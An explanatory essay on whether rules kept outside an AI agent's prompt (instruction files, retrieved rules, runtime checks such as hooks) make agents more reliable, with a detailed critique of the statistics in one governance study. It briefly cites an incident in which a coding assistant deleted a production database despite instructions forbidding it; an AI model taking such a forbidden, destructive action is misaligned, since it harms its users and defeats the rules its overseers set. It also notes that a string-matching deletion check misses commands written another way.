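# Do Rules and Knowledge Kept Outside the Prompt Make AI Agents More Reliable Than the Same Content in a Prompt?

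## What does it mean to keep an agent's rules outside the prompt?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as fixing a bug in a codebase or handling a customer's complaint. Developers often put the rules the agent must follow and the facts it needs in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it writes anything. They can also keep this content in files, a database or a separate program, which then supplies the model with text or checks what it does. Some researchers think this makes agents more reliable even when the rules and facts stay the same. The idea is difficult to test because "outside the prompt" covers arrangements that have little in common.

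### How an agent works

A language model takes text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A model by itself can therefore only produce text. To let it act, developers describe tools to it, such as a search of the order database or a function that issues refunds, and give it a format for requesting them. When the model writes a request in that format (a tool call), the surrounding software (the harness) runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A tool call is only a request, so no money moves until the harness runs the refund function.

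At each step, the model works from everything in its context window, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), the user's messages, earlier tool results and its own earlier output. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls the window a "working memory". Accuracy and recall fall as the text in it grows, an effect known as context rot. Anthropic's engineers report that the decline is less steep in some models but occurs in all of them. So a rule can remain in the window unchanged and still have less influence at step forty than at step two.

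The same prompt can also produce different output on different runs. One reason is that the software deliberately draws each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. Developers can turn this off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. The output can still vary, because a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, which slightly changes the results and occasionally changes which token is picked.

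*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes an experiment in which one model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further from there. When Thinking Machines rewrote the underlying arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers matched. Such differences are harmless in a short biography, but an agent feeds each output into its next step, so a small early difference can lead to a different tool call.

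### One rule in four places

An online shop might use an agent to answer complaints. The agent can look up orders, offer store credit and issue refunds, and one of the shop's rules is "no refund before a credit has been offered".

The simplest arrangement is a static prompt. The shop's developers write the rule into the system prompt, alongside the return periods and instructions on tone, and the model receives the whole prompt at every step, whether the customer wants money back or only a delivery date. When a customer asks for a refund, the model usually offers the credit first. On some runs, perhaps after a long exchange with an insistent customer, it calls the refund tool without offering the credit, and the harness executes the call and issues the refund.

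Suppose the developers move the rule to an instruction file, which is stored with the project and persists across conversations. Such files are now common for coding agents, under names like AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the program loads the project's CLAUDE.md in full at the start of each session and passes it to the model as a user message, just after the system prompt. Developers can share the file and track changes to it. When Claude Code condenses a long session to free up space, it rereads the main project file from disk, so the rule isn't lost in the summary. The move helps the model less than it helps the developers, because the model still receives the same words in much the same place. Anthropic also says that Claude treats the file as "context, not enforced configuration", that files of more than 200 lines may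 reduce adherence, and that if two rules conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

A developer can go further and have the rule loaded only when it is needed. Software outside the model tracks where each complaint stands. When the customer asks for money back, the software looks up the rules filed under refunds and builds a prompt with this rule and perhaps two others. The rule is hard to miss in such a short prompt, which is a plausible reason to expect better compliance. But if the software mistakes "this arrived broken" for a delivery question, the rule never reaches the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the structures that developers build around models, classes such cases as input-selection errors, in which the model reasons correctly but over the wrong context. Claude Code has a modest version of the same mechanism. A developer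 can tie a rule to certain files, and the rule loads only when Claude reads a matching file.

Finally, the developers can turn the rule into a runtime check, a small program that runs before the refund tool. When the model writes a call to refund an order, the check searches the shop's records for a credit offer on that order before the harness executes the call. If it finds none, it blocks the call and returns the reason to the model, which can then offer the credit and try again. In Claude Code, developers do this with hooks, scripts that run at fixed points in the agent's loop. Anthropic's reference page for hooks gives the example of a script that reads each proposed shell command and blocks it by returning "deny" if it contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything inside it.

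A check of this kind catches only what its written condition covers. The `rm -rf` script looks for one string, so it misses a deletion written another way. The refund check needs a record of the offer that a program can read, and if the agent can also send gift cards, the check doesn't block them.

### Supplying text and blocking actions

A rule in a static prompt, a rule in an instruction file and a rule fetched from a store all end up as text in the context window, which the model may or may not follow. Of the four arrangements, only the runtime check can stop the refund. The model can still propose a refund that breaks the rule, which is an attempted violation, but the check refuses it before it becomes a realised violation, a breach that takes effect.

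*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. A check outside the prompt that covered the deletion command would have blocked it, even if the model had produced the same output.

Researchers have used "externalised" both for rules that software enforces and for rules that are fetched into the prompt. Zhou and colleagues use "externalized governance" to mean permissions that the harness enforces, and they contrast this deterministic enforcement at the interface with the "probabilistic behavioral shaping" that a model gets from training. Guan, Cui and Juhász (2026), in *A Dual-Helix Governance Approach Towards Reliable Agentic Artificial Intelligence for WebGIS Development*, also want binding rules, and they object that a model "may probabilistically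 ignore" retrieved text. In their controlled experiment, however, the governance reached the model as a system prompt assembled afresh at each step, which is the fetched-rule arrangement and does not block any actions. Broadly, externalised governance means any persistent structure outside the prompt that supplies the model with text, checks its actions, or does both. This definition is fine as long as one asks which of these a given system does.

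The distinction is older than language-model agents. In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007) studied rule-governed environments for software agents and separated regimentation, which makes a violation impossible, from enforcement, which detects a violation and reacts to it. An online shop regiments a rule if it won't ship before the customer agrees to pay by card. A chess program does the same if it doesn't let a rook move like a bishop, whereas a player at a physical board can make that move and may go unnoticed. They did not want designers to regiment everything. A postal service could prevent damaged deliveries by making each addressee open and approve the parcel at the door, but this would be very slow. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) adds that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible.

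In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) applied this vocabulary to language models. They simulated markets in which models ran competing firms and a controller outside the prompt penalised collusion after it occurred. The controller never rewrote a firm's proposals. A structure can therefore sit wholly outside the prompt and have real consequences without blocking the forbidden act.

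### Reliability and the average

"More reliable" also needs a definition, because people tend to take it to mean "better on average". Suppose two agents each handle the same complaint five times and a reviewer scores every run out of ten.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Agent B | 9 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 2.6 |

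The averages are equal, but the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a run from the mean, is four times as large for B. If a member of staff has to redo anything that scores below 6, none of agent A's runs need redoing, but two in five of agent B's do, and nobody knows in advance which two. Someone who could run B five times and keep the best result would prefer B, but a shop with a live customer gets only one run.

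Operational reliability is how consistently an agent completes its tasks correctly and within the rules over repeated runs. It requires both consistency and good performance, so an agent that gets the same low score on every run is not reliable.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random at the same overall rate. The first is much easier to manage, because if the shop knows that its agent mishandles orders in foreign currency, it can send those orders to a person. Rabanser and colleagues split reliability into consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, which covers how often an agent breaks its constraints and how bad the consequences are. They deliberately leave safety out of the overall score because an average could make an agent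 look excellent even if it did something catastrophic 1% of the time.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim under test is that agents are more reliable when their rules and knowledge are held in a structure outside the prompt than when the same content is written in the prompt. Guan and colleagues state it strongly, calling unreliability in agents a governance problem that "cannot be resolved by model capability alone".

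An agent connected to a well-stocked knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) may be more reliable because it often has facts and rules that an agent with a bare prompt lacks. We would expect the extra information to help, so the improvement isn't evidence that structure matters. Another possible explanation is the model's capability. Forgotten rules and erratic runs are weaknesses of particular models, and a better model will have fewer of them wherever the rules are kept.

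These explanations predict different results. If information is responsible, a prompt containing the same rules and facts should close the gap. If weak models are responsible, the gap should shrink as models improve, until the structure is mostly overhead. If the structure itself is responsible, the gap should remain even with an equivalent prompt and better models. The truth could easily be a mixture, and the mixture may differ between text and checks. A correctly written refund check is more or less guaranteed to stop premature refunds through that tool, whichever model is used. The model can still affect how often the agent attempts such a refund and whether it finishes the job after a refusal. A step-specific prompt offers no such guarantee, so all of its benefit has to be measured.

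Rabanser and colleagues offer some evidence against simply waiting for better models. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that accuracy improved a lot over 24 months of releases, but reliability improved only a little. However, they compared models with each other, so their results don't show that keeping rules outside the model would work better.

Zhou and colleagues make the broadest case for the structural view, arguing that engineers have achieved many of the biggest improvements in reliability by changing what surrounds the model rather than the model itself. They base their explanation on the psychologist Donald Norman's work on cognitive artifacts. A shopping list replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easy one of recognising it on paper, without improving anyone's memory. They argue that, similarly, a model with stored memory doesn't have to reconstruct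 the past, and a model with a skill, a packaged procedure that the agent loads when a task calls for it, doesn't have to invent a workflow each time.

Zhou and colleagues' account seems right as a description of what engineers have been doing, but its causal claim still needs testing. The changes they credit include persistent memory, reusable skills, standard tool interfaces and limits on execution, which are very different things. Memory gives the model information it would otherwise lack, so the added information could explain a gain from memory just as well as keeping it outside the prompt could. Limits on execution block actions, so a finding about memory may not apply to them, or the reverse.

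They also concede that current benchmarks cannot show where the gains come from, because an improvement in the harness "will show up only as a higher pass rate". That makes it hard to see how anyone knows that many of the largest gains came from outside the model. And they accept that better models can make some of the structure redundant. For example, a model that reliably produces well-formed output needs less software to validate its format.

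The tests they suggest include ablations, which remove one component of the harness at a time and measure how much performance drops, and transfer tests, which keep the harness fixed and swap the model. An ablation would show which component a gain depends on, but removing a store of facts takes away information as well as structure, so it is still necessary to compare the harness with a prompt that has the same content. A transfer test would show whether the gain comes from the harness itself or depends on pairing it with a particular model.

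## What did the experiment that posed the question find?

Guan and colleagues set out to compare keeping content in an external structure with putting the same content in a prompt. One agent received its rules and facts in a static prompt, and another received rules fetched from a knowledge graph at each step. The agent with fetched rules scored slightly higher on average, and its scores varied about half as much from run to run. But each agent did the task only five times, and differences this large occur fairly often by chance. The agents also probably didn't have the same information.

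### Knowledge, behaviours and skills

Guan, Cui and Juhász build web maps and the software behind them, a field called WebGIS. They name five weaknesses of language models that hindered their work. Models lose track of long inputs, forget everything between sessions, vary from run to run, ignore some instructions and are slow to correct by retraining. Their remedy, dual-helix governance, moves facts into a permanent store and makes rules binding. An open-source program called AgentLoom implements it.

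AgentLoom keeps everything in a knowledge graph made of structured text files. Each entry (a node) has a short description and a path to a longer document. The model uses the descriptions to find relevant nodes and then reads their documents. The nodes form a tree, with extra links to show which rules apply to which procedures.

The nodes belong to three tracks. The knowledge track holds facts about the project and the field. The behaviour track holds rules, each with a priority of critical, high or medium. The skill track holds procedures, with their inputs and expected outputs. Before the agent uses a skill, it is supposed to fetch every behaviour linked to that skill and check its plan against them.

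For a project on mapping COVID-19 cases, one knowledge document explains that a map shaded by raw case counts mostly shows where people live. A behaviour document forbids such maps, requires rates per 10,000 residents and excludes areas with fewer than 50 residents. A skill document describes how to calculate the rates and points to a Python script for it. For an area with 1,385 residents and 11 cases, the script returns a rate of 79.42.

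When the agent discovers something about the project, it can also add a node to the graph and link it to existing ones. The software checks the node's format, and an "Agent Builder", who can be a person or another model, reviews it. The agent doing the work, the "Domain Expert", may not change the rules it works under.

Each behaviour in the behaviour track is a document that the model reads, and the model itself checks whether its plan complies. This amounts to the online shop's fetched refund rule with an added instruction to double-check. Guan and colleagues say that the track makes compliance mandatory, and in the abstract for their workshop at the 2026 symposium of UCGIS (2026), a consortium of universities for geographic information science, they promise "machine-executable protocols rather than suggestive instructions". However, they grant that in their experiment the governance still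 works through prompt text.

*Agentic-AI Research Roadmap* (Guan, 2025), the introductory page of the AgentLoom repository, gives an earlier description of the project that divides it differently. AgentLoom covered how agents learn, while a separate component called co-agenticOS was to supply the rules engine and verification. This may partly explain why AgentLoom on its own looks more like a well-organised library than a set of controls.

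### A trial run with a person helping

Before the controlled experiment, Guan and colleagues used AgentLoom on FutureShorelines, a web tool that shows Florida's coastal planners how far the sea may advance under different scenarios. The tool ran on a single 2,265-line JavaScript file full of fixed values for one lagoon, and the team wanted to adapt it for a nature reserve elsewhere. They estimated that reorganising the code by hand would take 80 to 120 hours.

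An agent running on OpenAI's gpt-5.2 split the file into six modules over three days. Logical lines of code fell from 1,086 to 555, and cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code, fell from 126 to 62. Warnings from an automatic code checker fell from 51 to 1. The knowledge graph grew from 28 nodes to 126 as the agent recorded what it found.

These are good results for the code, but they are weak evidence about governance, because no other agent attempted the job. The agent also had a good deal of human help. One of the researchers rejected a plan that would have overwritten the original files, and the person overseeing the work stepped in seven more times while the agent wrote the modules, for example to paste in error messages or point out a missing map layer. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the framework's contribution from the human's,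 which is one reason they ran an experiment without human intervention.

### Five steps, three agents

In the controlled experiment, a script led each agent through a similar reorganisation in five steps:

1. Gather the scattered settings into one configuration module.
2. Move the map code into a class called MapManager.
3. Move the chart code into ChartManager.
4. Move the code for buttons, sliders and tables into UIManager, and make it accessible to people who use a keyboard or screen reader.
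5. Write documentation that matches the code from the previous steps.

All the agents ran on gpt-5.2 and got the same task instructions, but their system prompts differed. In steps 1 to 4, the task instructions included the full legacy file, which is 2,432 lines long according to the supplement. The agents kept their conversation history from step to step.

The unguided agent had no project information beyond the task instructions and the code. The static agent got the same prompt of about 4,000 tokens at every step, which Guan and colleagues say contained all the background documents, facts and accessibility rules. The governed agent got a new prompt of about 1,400 tokens at each step. Software built this prompt by querying the knowledge graph for the rules relevant to that step and adding a list of what the agent had produced so far, such as the names of settings and methods.

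Each agent did the whole workflow five times. Guan and colleagues scored every run from 0 to 2 on six criteria: accuracy of domain facts (E1), accessibility (E2), consistent coding patterns (E3), coherence between steps (E4), rule compliance (E5) and accurate documentation (E6). They gave E4 and E5 a weight of 1.5, because they considered them most relevant to reliability, and scaled the total to a maximum of 10:

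score = (10 / 14) × (E1 + E2 + E3 + E6 + 1.5 × E4 + 1.5 × E5)

Programs did most of the scoring by searching the output. To score rule compliance, for example, a program checked that certain element names were unchanged and that the code didn't contain the word `MutationObserver`, a browser feature that the old code relied on and the new code was supposed to avoid. gpt-5.2 judged less mechanical criteria, such as coherence. None of the six criteria required running the finished dashboard to see whether it worked.

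| | Static prompt | Governed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score (out of 10) | 6.45 | 6.73 |
| Standard deviation over five runs | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Mean rule compliance (out of 2) | 1.30 | 1.66 |

Both agents beat the unguided one, as expected. Guan and colleagues accept that the difference between their means, 6.45 and 6.73, isn't statistically significant. They base their case on the smaller spread, which they report as significant, and on rule compliance, which was 28% higher. They argue that a smaller spread matters more in production than a slightly higher mean. That is sensible, but five runs are very few for estimating a spread.

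### Checking the statistics

The usual way to compare two spreads is an F-test, which takes the ratio of the variances (the squares of the standard deviations). From the printed figures, the ratio is 0.79² / 0.36² = 0.624 / 0.130, or about 4.8. Each variance comes from five runs and has four degrees of freedom, because the mean is estimated from the same data. If the two agents were equally consistent and their scores followed a normal distribution, a ratio at least this uneven, in either direction, would still appear about 16% of the time, which is above the conventional 5% threshold for significance.

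Guan and colleagues instead report an F of 0.15 with p = 0.047. They divide the governed agent's variance by the static agent's, which is fine, but the printed standard deviations then give an F of 0.21, and rounding is too small to explain the gap. The p-value is also one-sided, meaning it counts only the chance that the governed agent would come out this much steadier by luck, not the chance that the static agent would. The two-sided value for an F of 0.15 is 0.09. Some researchers would defend a one-sided test here because the theory predicted the direction, but with the printed standard deviations even the one-sided value is 0.08.

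Five runs per condition are too few to estimate the difference in variability precisely. With 4 and 4 degrees of freedom, F exceeds 9.6 only 2.5% of the time. Dividing and multiplying the observed variance ratio of 4.8 by 9.6, then taking square roots, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 6.8 for the ratio of standard deviations. The data are therefore compatible with a static prompt making scores anywhere from somewhat less variable than governance does to nearly seven times as variable.

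The static agent might be erratic in general, but one bad run could also account for the whole difference. Four runs at 6.8 and one at 5.0, for example, have a mean of 6.44 and a standard deviation of 0.80, almost exactly the static agent's figures.

For the means, Guan and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference and doesn't assume that both groups have the same spread:

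t = (6.73 − 6.45) / √(0.79²/5 + 0.36²/5) = 0.28 / 0.39 ≈ 0.72

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.50. The paper reports t = 1.60 and p = 0.169. Neither p-value is significant, but a t of 1.60 cannot come from these means and standard deviations. It also conflicts with the reported effect size, a Cohen's d of 0.46 (the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation). With five runs in each group, t is d multiplied by √(5/2), which gives 0.73.

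| | Reported | Recomputed from the printed means and standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio, governed / static | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| p-value for the variances | 0.047 (one-sided) | 0.16 (two-sided), 0.08 (one-sided) |
| Welch's t | 1.60 | 0.72 |
| Degrees of freedom for t | 5.18 | 5.59 |
| p-value for the means | 0.169 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's d | 0.46 | 0.46 |

When two groups are the same size, Welch's formula for degrees of freedom depends only on the ratio of the variances, and the reported 5.18 corresponds to a ratio of about 6.6. An F of 0.15 implies nearly the same ratio (1 / 0.15 is 6.7). The two reported tests are therefore consistent with each other but not with the printed standard deviations. My best guess is an innocent mix-up, in which the tests were computed from one set of scores and the summary figures from another.

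The scores of the individual runs would settle the matter. The paper itself gives means, standard deviations and a box plot. Guan and colleagues write that the notebooks with their results are in the public AgentLoom repository, but according to Guan's introductory page, last updated in December 2025, the experimental data were then in a private repository. This may have changed.

The worst cases of 4.8 for the static agent and 6.0 for the governed one look like calculated bounds rather than scores from actual runs, because they match the mean minus two standard deviations (4.87 and 6.01). No static run can have scored as low as 4.8. None of five numbers can lie more than 1.79 sample standard deviations from their mean, so the lowest possible score among the five static runs is about 5.0.

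Rule compliance looks like the more promising result, but the fetched rules didn't improve the other five criteria overall. By the scoring formula, the governed agent's gain of 0.36 on compliance adds 0.36 × 1.5 × 10 / 14, or 0.39 points, to its total. That total was only 0.28 points higher than the static agent's, so the governed agent scored about 0.1 points lower on the other criteria combined. This deficit is tiny and may well be noise. Without a standard deviation for the compliance scores, we can't test whether the compliance gain is noise too.

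### Did both agents have the same information?

The prompts in Guan and colleagues' supplement cast doubt on their claim that the static agent had access to "the exact same information" as the governed one. If the information was the same, any real difference between the agents must come from how the prompts were organised.

One of the scorer's checks is that `scenario-changed`, a message one module sends to the others when the user picks a different sea-level scenario, contains the year, the level and the height in feet. The governed agent's prompt for step 4 lists these three fields, but the static prompt, as printed, doesn't include them. The agent with the static prompt could hardly have copied them from the legacy file either, because the new events were meant to replace the old mechanism. The governed prompt also lists element names that the scorer checks for, such as `ej-polygons1`.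 The static prompt only has an instruction to match the names in the page template, though the agent could find the names in the old code.

The printed static prompt is also only about 300 tokens long, although its caption calls it the full prompt and gives its length as 4,000. The supplement may show an abridged version, and the missing 3,700 tokens may have contained the event fields and everything else. If so, the comparison may have been fairer than it looks, but a reader can't verify this.

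The list of earlier results is a clearer difference between the two agents. At each step, the software gave the governed agent a list of the settings and methods it had already created, which grew from 4 entries to 17. The static agent had its earlier code somewhere in the conversation but no such summary. Two criteria, coherence and documentation, reward accurate reuse of these names. A running summary could be a useful part of an external structure, but one could just as easily add it to a static prompt. Because the experiment added the summary and changed how the rules were delivered at the same time, we can't tell which change helped.

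Guan, Cui and Juhász argue that the benefit can't come from a larger volume of text, because the governed prompts were shorter, at 1,400 tokens against 4,000. But they also list as a limitation that the governed agent retrieved *more* tokens than the static prompt contained. These statements could both be true if the second refers to the whole workflow. Five prompts of 1,400 tokens total 7,000, and if they overlap little, they contain more distinct text than one 4,000-token prompt repeated five times. In that case, the governed agent received material that the static agent did not.

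The paper explains the compliance result by saying that models ignore rules buried in a "massive static prompt" as the context grows. This could be right, but the 4,000 tokens of rules were a small part of what the model read. At roughly ten tokens per line, one copy of the legacy file is about 24,000 tokens, and the instructions for each of the first four steps included a copy. Replacing 4,000 tokens of rules with 1,400 barely changes the total. If the short prompt helped, it was probably because it named the few rules that mattered at that step rather than because it saved space.

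Much of the paper's discussion of how governance overcomes the weaknesses of models relies on mistakes made by the unguided agent. It rounded a sea-level value of 0.54 to 0.5, renamed `ej-polygons1` to `ej-polygons` and left the height in feet out of the event message. These mistakes show that an agent needs to know the rules. The static prompt also contained rules against rounding values and renaming elements, so the mistakes are not evidence for keeping the rules outside the prompt.

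### The authors' replies

Guan and colleagues anticipate several of these objections. They reply to the objection about extra tokens that automatically retrieving dense, relevant text is a feature of governance, not a confound. That is reasonable advice for a developer, who benefits if a knowledge graph makes it easier to give the agent more of what it needs. But the experiment was meant to find out whether structure helps when the information is the same, and in this reply they concede that it was not the same.

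They make a similar argument about the static prompt, which one team wrote by hand and a different team might have written better. They argue that a knowledge graph solves the problem of subjectivity in hand-written prompts, and that their prompt represents a realistic best effort. But people also choose what goes into the graph. Pasting every document in the graph into a single prompt would have avoided the problem, because it requires no judgement and keeps the content identical.

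The experiment also had no arm with ordinary retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents at each step and adds the closest matches to the prompt. The paper leaves this comparison to future work and describes retrieval and governance as complementary, which seems to understate how much the comparison matters. Any advantage the governed agent has came from text retrieved at each step, so the obvious alternative to test is a plain search over the same documents. If that did equally well, the tracks, priorities and links would be unnecessary.

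Their reply about the judge is better. They acknowledge that gpt-5.2 may be biased when it assesses qualitative criteria, but point out that fixed checks determined the scores for rule compliance and domain accuracy. So the compliance gain doesn't depend on a model's opinion, but the spread of the total scores does, at least partly, because gpt-5.2 can score the same output differently from one reading to the next.

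The paper justifies its small number of runs by citing the cost of long workflows and arguing that in applied software engineering "practical impact often supersedes traditional p-value thresholds". The argument has some merit, since a result that misses the 5% threshold isn't proof that nothing happened, and halving the spread would matter a lot to anyone running such an agent. But five runs were too few to establish the practical impact. Fifteen runs of five steps each required only 75 main responses from the model, so a few more runs would surely have been worth the money.

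The scores also suggest that the behaviour track does not enforce its rules. With governance in place, the agent still broke some of them, averaging 1.66 out of 2 for rule compliance. The scorer could find a forbidden `MutationObserver` with a simple text search. If the harness had run the same search before accepting each module, it could have blocked every module containing that word. The experiment had no arm with a runtime check of this kind.

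### The COVID-19 maps

In the second experiment, an ablation, no person corrected the agent's work. The agent had to build an interactive web map of COVID-19 risk in Miami-Dade County, using the locations of cases in January 2021 and the population of each small census area. This time a language model acted as Agent Builder and constructed the knowledge graph.

Guan and colleagues compared the full framework with an unguided baseline and with three versions that each lacked one track. To remove a track, they deleted its part of the graph and the documents it referred to, cleared the editor's stored memory, and told the agent not to rebuild what was missing. Each of the five setups produced three maps. The three authors scored all 15 maps in random order, without knowing which setup had made them, on five criteria worth up to 2 points each. The criteria covered the choice of statistics, colours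 and classification, layers, notes on uncertainty, and whether the map worked.

| Version | Mean score (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Full framework | 8.33 |
| Without knowledge | 8.00 |
| Without behaviours | 7.22 |
| Without skills | 6.33 |
| Unguided baseline | 6.22 |

Guan, Cui and Juhász tentatively conclude from the order of the scores that skills contributed most and knowledge least. If this holds up, it is a little awkward for the theory, because knowledge and behaviours are the two strands of the helix, and an agent with both but no skills scored barely higher than an agent with nothing. But the differences are small. Each mean summarises nine scoresheets (three maps, three raters), so the gap between 6.33 and 6.22 is one point in total.

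They tested the differences with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the maps from worst to best and measures how unevenly the ranks are distributed among the versions. The result, H = 6.675 and p = 0.15, isn't significant. They emphasise the effect size instead, an epsilon-squared of 0.48, which they call large. This figure is H divided by one less than the number of maps, or 6.675 / 14. But with five versions, H averages 4 even when the versions are all equally good, so chance alone gives an epsilon-squared of about 0.29 on average, which makes 0.48 much less impressive.

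They attribute the lack of significance mainly to the sample size, and they are right that the design made an effect hard to detect. There are 20 ways to divide six maps into two groups of three. Even if all three governed maps had outranked all three baseline maps, a two-sided rank test would have given p = 2/20, or 0.10, so no result in that comparison could have reached the usual 0.05 threshold.

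Even with more runs, this experiment couldn't have answered the question about structure, because deleting a track also deletes its information, and no agent received the same content in an ordinary prompt. Some evidence suggests that the information caused much of the improvement. The scoring criteria came from Mooney and Juhász (2020), *Mapping COVID-19*, an article about how web maps can mislead the public. The Agent Builder's prompt included this article and described it as very important, and the resulting knowledge graph turned its recommendations into guidelines. The framework therefore gave the agent the source of the scoring criteria, while the task prompt pointed only to the data files. Almost half of the total gain came from one criterion, notes on uncertainty and data sources, where the baseline scored 0.33 and the full framework 1.33. The framework's rules called for a discussion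 of the data's limitations and the task prompt didn't, so adding a sentence to the prompt might have achieved the same improvement.

The tracks also overlap in content, which makes the ranking hard to interpret. The instruction to adjust case counts for population appears in a knowledge document, a behaviour and a skill, so deleting one track leaves it in the other two. On the criterion that rewards this adjustment, the version without knowledge and the version without behaviours each scored a perfect 2.00, slightly above the full framework's 1.89. Guan, Cui and Juhász suggest that the model often makes the adjustment unprompted, which the baseline's score of 1.67 supports. Either way, a small drop after a deletion doesn't show that the deleted track was unimportant.

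Neither experiment varied the model. Guan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "structure, not just capability, determines LLM reliability in specialized domains", and that developers can adopt their method without waiting for smarter models. They can't know this without testing other models, because a stronger model than gpt-5.2 might have followed the static prompt just as consistently.

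## What must be held equal, and how many runs are needed?

To test fairly whether keeping rules and knowledge outside the prompt makes agents more reliable, researchers need to give every agent the same rules and facts, change one other thing at a time, and run each version often enough to tell a real difference from luck. Guan and colleagues changed several things at once and ran each agent five times. At least ten differences between two agents, apart from where developers keep the rules, can make one perform better. Separating the effects of these differences requires about seven versions of the agent, each run at least 17 times, or several hundred times for some questions.

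### Content and length

Content is the most obvious confound (a second difference between the agents that could explain the result). *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) reports a test in which one model attempted the same 30 tasks in simulated everyday apps, using different sets of skills. It succeeded 23% of the time with no skills, 40% with useful ones and 20% with harmful ones written for the same purposes. Only the content of the skills differed between the last two conditions, so content alone changed the success rate by about 20 percentage points.

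The control is a prompt with the same content, such as one with every document from the store pasted in. When the two versions need different formats, someone has to check that nothing went missing. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists each skill's essential content in a ledger, generates every rewritten version from it, and audits the results for omissions and additions. The paper acknowledges that length, order, emphasis and wording could still differ. *Contractual Skills* (2026) compares a structured skill format with a simpler control, an ordinary document that has similar information but lacks the format's special fields.

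A difference in the amount of text can bias the comparison in either direction. Short lists of rules are easier to follow than long ones. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once, and by 80 rules no model produced a response that followed them all. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that independently follows each rule 95% of the time will follow all 80 less than 2% of the time. If the online shop's static prompt has 80 rules and its step-specific prompt has five, the scorer should mark both agents on the same five.

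Extra text can also help when it contains none of the rules. To test for this, an experimenter can add a placebo, text of matching length that should have no effect. Placebos are surprisingly hard to write. For a news-writing skill, *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) used general newsroom advice without any of the graded rules. One model still produced the graded usage of "over" in 15 of 43 news briefs with the placebo, compared with 1 without it. The filler therefore has to come from an unrelated activity. Padding the step-specific prompt with such filler to the length of the static prompt would show whether brevity explains the gain.

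### Timing, position and priority

A static prompt sits at the start of the context, but software that fetches rules can insert them just before the agent acts. If the fetched rules work better, the reason may only be that they appear later in the context.

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) measured such effects by moving conflicting instructions around while keeping their text fixed, using almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the model. When the same instructions arrived in separate messages, models followed the first in only 23% to 63%. Splitting a message in two can therefore change which instruction a model follows. A rule with no competing instruction may be less sensitive to its position, though,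 and the shop's refund rule has a competing instruction only when a customer pushes back.

Developers of coding agents already time reminders deliberately. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes software that injects a reminder when the agent needs it, such as after a failed edit, and warns that reminders on every iteration become noise. In *From Plan to Action* (2026), reinserting the same plan every five steps improved DeepSeek-V3's compliance with it but left the other models' compliance about the same. The control for timing is to give a second agent the full set of rules at exactly the moments when the first agent receives its fetched rules.

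The type of message that carries a rule can also affect how much priority a model gives it. Developers train many models to rank the system prompt above user messages, and user messages above tool results. This should put an external store at a disadvantage when the agent looks up rules with a tool, but models don't always follow the ranking. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, Laddha and colleagues found that a policy at the start of the system message took precedence less often than the same text at the start as a labelled user message, by 6 to 49 points in every model. When Eliav moved a block of 160 rules between the system prompt and the user's turn, the move helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth. Nobody can correct for an effect this inconsistent afterwards, so every version has to deliver the rules in the same type of message.

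### Memory, second attempts and missing tools

An external structure often keeps notes on what the agent has done so far, such as the governed agent's list of settings and methods in Guan and colleagues' experiment. Because these notes add new information, every version should get them unless the experiment is testing memory itself. In that case, an irrelevant memory is a useful comparison. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), adding a memory improved the result in 36% of cases where the memory contained the answer, 7% of matched cases where it wasn't expected to help, and 9% of randomly chosen cases. Without those comparisons, the memory would have been credited with some improvements it probably didn't cause.

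A runtime check both stops an action and gives the agent another attempt. Suppose an agent handles 80% of refunds correctly. If a check catches every mistake and the agent gets one more attempt with the same chance of success, it will handle 96% correctly (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80). The static agent, which has the rules only in its prompt, gets no second attempt and no signal that it made a mistake. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) addressed this with a version in which the agent reviewed each of its own pending changes against the same policy and checklist, without a separate verifier. The verifier in the main version ran on the same model as the agent, so any improvement could not have come from a stronger model correcting a weaker one.

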